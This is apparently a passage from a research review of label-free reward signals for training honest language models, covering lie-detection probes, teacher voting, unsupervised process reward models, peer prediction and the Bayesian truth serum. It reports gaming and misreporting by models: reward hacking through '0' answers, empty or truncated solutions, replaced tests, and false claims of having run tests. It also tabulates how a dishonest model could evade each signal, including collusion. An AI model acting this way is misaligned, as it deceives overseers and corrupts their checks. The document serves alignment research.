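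The probe's results are harder to interpret. Casademunt and colleagues fitted it to 306 pairs of texts. In each pair, the assistant makes the same true statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and the texts differ only in whether the user asked for accurate or false information. The labels therefore record the instruction, not whether the statement is true. Jayabahu tried a similar design with replies that contained no claim about the secret bit, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions. Success on this kind of training data is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

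On the censored topics, the probe for Qwen3-32B flagged 85.7% of false answers but also 43.0% of truthful ones. The researchers chose a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary chat responses, so the probe may have been reacting partly to the sensitive subject matter. The smaller model's probe did much better, flagging 68.7% of false answers and 3.2% of truthful ones. But the false-alarm rates reported for that model appear to be based on only about 31 truthful answers, in which case 3.2% is a single false alarm. On the tuning questions, both probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. The probe results are some evidence that the models represent their own falsehoods as false, but the models' judgments of their own answers are better evidence.

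### What a method without labels would lack

Asking a model to judge its own answers is a label-free signal, and it did better than the probes on these censored models. It worked because the training that taught the models to censor their answers had mostly not changed how they judged someone else's. This may not be true of other models. To check, a developer would again need some answers known to be false.

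Rewarding agreement among the smaller model's answers would have reinforced its censorship more often than it corrected it. Counting how often its ten answers mentioned or contradicted each fact amounts to a majority vote. Before any honesty training, this vote favored the truth on 26.5% of the facts and contradicted it on 43.8%, and the answers never mentioned the rest. For Qwen3-32B, which censors less, the vote was right on 68.8% and wrong on 22.2%.

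CCS would have trouble with the secret-bit game even if its data included rivals, because a probe that follows the rewarded answer can have as low a loss as one that follows the secret bit. At the last layer, where the model is about to give its answer, the rewarded answer could well be more salient than the secret bit.

In this game, one more bit of information would separate the two probes, but it has to come from a labeled rival case. A labeled ally case shows which end of each probe means "true" but doesn't distinguish between the probes. This may also help explain why labels added so little in EleutherAI's experiments, since all of them came from Alice's prompts. Burns hoped that a few bits would be enough to pick out a model's own beliefs from a short list of candidates. A few may be enough, but they have to come from cases where the model says something it doesn't believe, which Smith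 and colleagues found hard to label.

Developers could create such cases by telling a model to lie about facts the developers already know, as von Klinski and colleagues did to fit their more reliable probe. This works only if instructed lies resemble the lies a model learns to tell for a reward. Jayabahu found some evidence that they do. When instructed and reward-trained models lied equally reliably, ally-only probes were reversed just as completely on both. But the two kinds of model still differed a few tokens before the answer, and the comparison doesn't show that a probe fitted on instructed lies would detect learned ones.

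## Which signals are designed to stay informative under training?

No label-free signal has proved safe to train on indefinitely, but several designs hold up better than a plain majority vote. Depending on the design, the reward comes from another view of the same question, a separate scoring model, a program that checks the answer, or a rule that scores answers by how much they help predict other answers. Some of these designs delayed collapse, and a few prevented it for a whole training run. Most of the tests measured correctness, and only the prediction-based rules have been tested on models that had a reason or an instruction to say something false.

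### Labels from another view

When the label comes from a vote among a model's own answers, the model can earn the full reward by answering "0" to every question. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to make this harder.

In the first, another model rephrases each question. The model in training answers both versions eight times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. In the second, the labels come from a majority vote of a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model. After each step, the teacher's weights move a little toward those of the model in training:

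$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{model}}.$$

The value of $\alpha$ starts at about 0.99 and rises toward 1, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. In a run of 300 steps, the original model's weights would still make up just over a fifth of the teacher's weights at the end. A model that suddenly started answering "0" would get no reward, because the teacher would still be giving other answers.

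On the MATH problems, training stayed stable with rephrased questions and with the teacher, but collapsed with majority voting and with two certainty rewards. On about 14,000 of the harder DAPO problems, training with rephrased questions collapsed too, but training with the teacher did not. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO.

| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
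|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Vote on the same question | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Teacher's vote | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Teacher's vote on the rephrased question | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |
| Correct answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |

The untrained model did much worse on GSM8K than on MATH500, although GSM8K is easier, so much of the gain on GSM8K probably came from learning how to present an answer. On the other three tests, training with correct labels still worked better than every label-free method.

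Zhang and colleagues give an example of collapse in a model trained by majority voting. Asked for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is a nested fraction reduced to lowest terms, the model correctly worked out that the fraction is 109/33 and the sum is 142, then gave "0" as its final answer. If the written steps reflect what the model had computed, the "0" is closer to a dishonest answer than to a mistake.

Rephrasing doesn't rule out this strategy, because a model that answers "0" to both versions still gets the full reward. He et al. therefore group it with rewards that come only from the model itself. Zhang et al. suggest that it lasted longer on MATH because those questions can be rephrased in more varied ways.

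The teacher blocks sudden changes, much as KL regularization does, but it starts with all the original model's errors. If the original model usually lies about some topic, the teacher's vote will reward the lie. Freezing the teacher completely isn't better, because the accuracy of a frozen teacher's labels stayed nearly flat, while that of the updated teacher's labels rose steadily. But updates could also let a false answer gradually enter the labels. Zhang and colleagues' runs on DAPO lasted about 300 steps, or nearly three passes through the data, so they don't show whether this would happen in longer training.

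### A separate model that scores each step

Another option is to train a scoring model and then use it to reward a different model. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers usually train one on solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without those marks in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

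They had a language model read a solution with a "+" after each step up to some point and a "−" after the next one. If the first error is at step $j$, the score of that labeling is

$$\log p^-_j+\sum_{t<j}\log p^+_t,$$

where $p^+_t$ and $p^-_t$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two marks after step $t$. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. An error at step 2 then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. An error at step 1 has 0.10, an error at step 3 has 0.11, and a solution without errors has 0.16. The best label is therefore an error at step 2.

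Gadetsky and colleagues scored about 13 solutions together, so the labels of earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. This resembles the search for coherent labels and has the same weakness, since marking every solution as correct, or every solution as wrong from the first step, could produce a very high score. They added a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch had such labels. They also rewarded the scoring model for staying uncertain. When this reward was too small, the joint score was highest, but the model's predictions became almost fixed early in training.

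The resulting model was better at finding the first error in a solution than the language model it came from. On a set of olympiad problems, its F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 29.4 to 42.7.

They then used it to reward three other models during reinforcement learning and compared it with a process reward model that had the same design but was trained on human labels.

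| Model in training | Rewarded by the labeled model | Rewarded by the label-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked the reward within 50 iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked the reward after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about iteration 30 | One correct step, then nothing, from about iteration 100 |

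The last model was asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$. It received a reward of 0.99 out of 1, even though it wrote only that $2n-7$ must be 3 or −3 and never gave the sum.

This happened partly because a solution's reward was roughly its lowest step score, so adding a step could never raise the reward and could easily lower it. A model that has written one safe step does best by stopping there. Adding rewards for correct final answers on 10% of the problems did not reliably delay the hacking.

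Surprisingly, the label-free scorer was harder to exploit than the labeled one. To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another scorer by supervised learning on labels from the label-free scorer. With this scorer, Qwen2.5-7B stopped giving empty replies and instead wrote whole solutions as a single long step, which is still hacking but much less harmful. They conclude that the type of hacking depends mainly on the pattern of the labels, not on how the scorer learned from them. They don't know which feature of the label-free pattern helps.

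A separate scorer's activations stay fixed, like those of a frozen copy, but the trained model's outputs can still shift toward the scorer's mistakes, as they did here. In a test of honesty, the equivalent of the single correct step would be a true but incomplete answer. For example, a model that had skipped some tests could accurately describe the ones it ran and not mention the rest. A scorer that judges each statement separately would not penalize the omission.

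### Checks outside the model

Programs can check some answers without an answer key. A computer can run code against tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a formal proof. A program can also check a proposed antiderivative by comparing numerical values at a few points, even if the antiderivative was hard to find. According to He and colleagues, rewards of this kind should scale better than agreement or certainty, because changes to the model do not make a compiler less accurate.

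Their own experiment used a weaker check, in which the model judges its own answers. They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 8 can make 29 as 3 × 7 + 8. Checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one. The model wrote a solution, then reread it under a second prompt and judged whether it was right. That verdict was used as the reward.

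Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model had started producing wrong answers that passed its own check. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions rose throughout. Both models ended up more accurate than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. An instruction-tuned model started above 60% accuracy and reached more than 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base model of the same size learned with only one of the prompts.

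He et al. count self-verification as an external reward, but the checker has the same weights as the model it checks, so training can change the checker too. When the check is arithmetic, the verdicts can go only so far wrong before the model would have to misjudge a simple sum, whereas a question such as "Is this plan safe?" provides no such limit.

Checks against outside facts settle few questions about honesty, because they test whether a statement is true, not whether it matches what the model internally represents. A program can catch some lies this way, for example by comparing a coding model's claim that it ran every test with the log. But no program can check whether a model believes its own safety assessment, or whether it left out a doubt. The check would also give the same low reward to an honest mistake and a lie. Where checking is easy, developers can train directly for correct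 answers, so they have less need for a signal of honesty.

Models can also attack the check, as Wong and colleagues' models did when they replaced the tests they were supposed to pass.

### Paying answers for predicting other answers

Economists have a method called peer prediction for questions without an answer key. A person's payment depends on how well their report helps predict what others report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied this method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

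Several models answer the same question. A scoring model, which can be much weaker than they are, estimates the probability of one answer, $A_t$, both before and after it reads another, $A_s$. The score that $A_s$ earns is

$$\log_2P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log_2P(A_t),$$

averaged over all the answers and scoring models. If reading an honest answer raises the probability of another answer from 0.02 to 0.08, the honest answer earns 2 bits. If reading a misleading answer lowers it to 0.01, the misleading answer loses 1 bit. An informed answer can even help predict wrong ones, since someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip.

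Truth-telling is an equilibrium under this rule when the participants and scoring models share the same prior beliefs, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Qiu and colleagues also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward on average. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are many participants and scoring models, drawn from the same population.

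Even with this guarantee, some dishonest equilibria can score as high as the honest one. If all participants said "No" when they meant "Yes" and the scoring model expected this, their answers would predict one another just as well.

To test peer prediction in training, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

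They take this as a sign that the method withstands optimization pressure, but the pressure was mild. The answers came from four copies of Llama, and only one had instructions to deceive. The training was also off-policy, which in Cundy and Gleave's experiment rarely led to evasion even with a mediocre lie detector.

Without training, the scores often separated honest from deceptive answers best when the scoring model was much weaker than the models it scored. A 360-million-parameter model scored the honest version of Qwen2.5-3B above the deceptive version on 80% of questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scoring model can't work out the answer itself and so depends more on what it reads. The pattern has exceptions, such as a 3-billion-parameter model that scored the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on only 44% of questions. The scores' correlation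 with accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across topics in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

The most serious problem is collusion, which the theorems don't cover. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller scoring model, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed with three.

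### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't need a scoring model. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer $k$ then earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Answers therefore earn more when they are more common than people expected. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

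Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true, and a model gives many answers when asked whether it is true. The table shows what each answer earns if every respondent makes the same prediction.

| Situation | Answered "True" | Predicted "True" | Score for "True" | Score for "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer agree with the user than predicted | 70% | 80% | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| More agree with the user than predicted | 70% | 60% | 0.15 | −0.29 |
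| First row with every report reversed | 30% | 20% | 0.41 | −0.13 |
| Everyone agrees and predicts it | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |

In the first row, the correct answer wins although it is in the minority. A majority vote would have rewarded "True". In the second row, the sycophantic answer wins because the predictions were too low.

The argument for honesty is that holding an opinion is evidence that others hold it too. Suppose that 80% of respondents privately think "True" on half of all questions, and 20% do on the other half. Someone who thinks "True" should expect 68% of the others to think so too, while someone who thinks "False" should expect 32% to think "True". So people tend to underestimate how common the opposite view is. If everyone else is honest, an honest answer scores 0.13 on average and the opposite answer scores −0.43. In a large group with a shared prior, honesty is an equilibrium.

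In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used this score as a training reward. They treated 64 samples from one model as the respondents and assumed that each had its own private view of the answer. Under that assumption, they proved that in a large group a sycophantic answer gets a lower reward on average than an honest one, even when some of the group is sycophantic. They didn't prove that training makes a model less sycophantic.

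They also proved that a group can't raise the score for its answers by agreeing to respond some other way. But if every sample reverses its answer, as in the third row, the group gets the same score as if it were honest. Any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores lower, so a model that starts out mostly honest should stay that way.

To test for sycophancy, SmolLM3-3B was asked each of 100 true-or-false questions with and without a user's opinion. Before training, 23% of its answers changed when the opinion was added, and after training, 4% did. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers with the same algorithm reduced sycophancy to 5%. Fine-tuning on labeled examples reduced it to 1%, using about one eightieth of the compute.

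The results on other models were much weaker. Sycophancy on the same test didn't fall in Llama, Qwen or Gemma models of similar size, though Qwen had less room to improve. A Phi-3 model collapsed until it gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion, which counts as zero sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues had to use correct labels to pick an earlier version of that model. SmolLM3 also collapsed when they left out the prediction score.

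Other tests suggest that the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy by 14 percentage points, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on the answer. Robust BTS, a variant that makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, did not reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum, a simpler rule with a weaker guarantee, reduced it by 15 points without using predictions.

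Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the method helps because it gives extra reward to rare answers. If so, the method may suit sycophancy in particular, since pressure from a user makes one wrong answer unusually common. It would be less suited to a lie that appears in only a few samples.

### What would a dishonest model have to do?

The designs are easiest to compare on one example, the coding model that skipped some tests and claims it ran them all. For each design, the table shows what a dishonest model would have to do to get as much reward as an honest one.

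| Source of the reward | What the dishonest model must do |
|---|---|
| Vote on a rephrased question | Tell the same lie however the question is worded |
| Vote of a slowly updated copy | Tell lies the copy already tells, or change slowly enough for the copy to follow |
| Separate model that scores each step | Make only true statements and leave out the skipped tests |
| Log of the tests | Falsify the log |
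| Peer prediction | Have enough of the other answers tell the same lie |
| Bayesian truth serum | Tell the lie in every sample and predict that every sample will |

If the model can't write to the log, falsifying it is the hardest of these. Repeating a lie in different words is the easiest, and leaving something out isn't much harder.

The last two rows are easier to satisfy for samples from one model than for a group of strangers. Prelec designed his method for surveys, where respondents would have to find one another and agree on a story to coordinate. Samples from the same model share all their weights, so a change that makes one sample lie tends to make the others lie too, without any planning.

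The Bayesian truth serum also can't reward an honest group more than a dishonest one, because in the version that Mytsyk and colleagues used, the scores in a group always add up to zero. The reward only moves probability from some answers to others, so it favors honesty only while the samples disagree. Once every sample tells the same lie and predicts that the others will too, they all score zero and the reward can't correct the lie.

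Mixtures of honest and reversed answers earn less reward, which protects a mostly honest model. But a model that already reverses nearly all its answers on some topic, and predicts that it will, also loses reward if some of its samples become honest. Because the score treats each question separately, a model could be honest on most topics and reversed on one.

Using different models as respondents would make coordination harder. Tan and colleagues found that two models seldom make the same consistent error, and Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction could still detect deception when the participants came from three model families. In those tests, however, the deceptive models were following instructions or had separately learned to mislead people. If developers trained all the models on the same peer prediction reward, the models could learn the same lie without communicating, because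 each would get more reward by matching the others.
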